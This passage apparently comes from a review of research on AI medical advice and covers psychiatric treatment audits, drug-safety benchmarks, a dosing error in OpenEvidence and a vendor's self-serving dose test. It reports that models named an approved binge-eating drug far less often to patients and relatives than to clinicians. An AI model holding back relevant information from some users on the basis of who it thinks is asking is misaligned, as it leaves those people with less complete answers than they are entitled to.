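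The best study of psychiatric advice from current models is a November 2026 audit by Flathers and colleagues, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 19 short cases, each in the words of a clinician, a relative and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers without giving the models any guidance. The researchers used no answer key because experts disagree so much. Instead, they had 29 of the models also rate a list of treatments for each case, including 139 drugs, from −3 to +3 as a first choice, to compare what a model recommended with how it rated the same treatment.

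Between 3% and 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments it had rated below zero. GPT-4 showed a similar inconsistency in 2023, but many of these cases can be explained by the conditions the models attached to their recommendations. The models rated the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone slightly below zero as first treatments for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but 291 of the 293 answers that recommended them did so as add-on treatments or for patients who had only partly improved on another drug. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that it was not a first choice. The two exceptions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

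The models in this audit therefore usually place these drugs at the right point in a sequence, much as the Texas algorithm did. But the cases were short, and most included no treatment history. They did not test for the kind of error GPT-4 made, which was failing to account for a patient's blood pressure or past seizure when it counted against an otherwise sensible drug.

The advice also depended on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When the models were asked simply what to recommend, 92% of their answers to clinicians included the drug, compared with 36% of those to relatives and 18% of those to patients. Some caution towards patients is reasonable, since they cannot prescribe the drug. But a doctor who types a question casually could get a less complete answer than one who writes in the style of a medical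 chart.

### Wrong doses and tests by vendors

The Perlis studies scored only the choice of drug, but a suitable drug at the wrong dose can still injure the patient. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated consultations to test whether models notice medication risks, drawing on a database of 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 drug interactions. The models still had problems with medication safety. A database like this could also supply the fixed rules for a hybrid system.

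Products already in wide use make dosing errors too. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports on a study of OpenEvidence, a medical search and advice tool that, according to its maker, almost two-thirds of US physicians use. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that it gave a dangerously high dose for a heart drug and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. The second error shows that a tool that searches for its own guidance can find a sound study of the wrong situation. Perlis and colleagues avoided this risk by choosing the guideline excerpt themselves. These examples show that such errors happen, but not how often.

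Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to doctors and hospitals, published a broader test in October 2026. The company found frequent dosing errors in general-purpose models and better results from its own new dose checker, according to Hughes (2026) in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. Doximity had an obvious interest in that result. It was launching the checker, DoseCheck, and using reliability as a major selling point against competitors, according to Landi (2026) in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*. More than 190 health systems had bought its AI products, up from 165 a quarter earlier.

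The general models may well have made the errors that Doximity describes, since the Wisconsin team found a serious error in a specialised product. The comparison with DoseCheck is harder to trust, because a company that knows its product's strengths can choose questions that suit it. In a fair comparison, outside pharmacists would write the questions and grade the answers without knowing which system produced them, as in the MYCIN evaluation of the 1970s. The questions should also include correct doses, just as tests of alert software need harmless orders.
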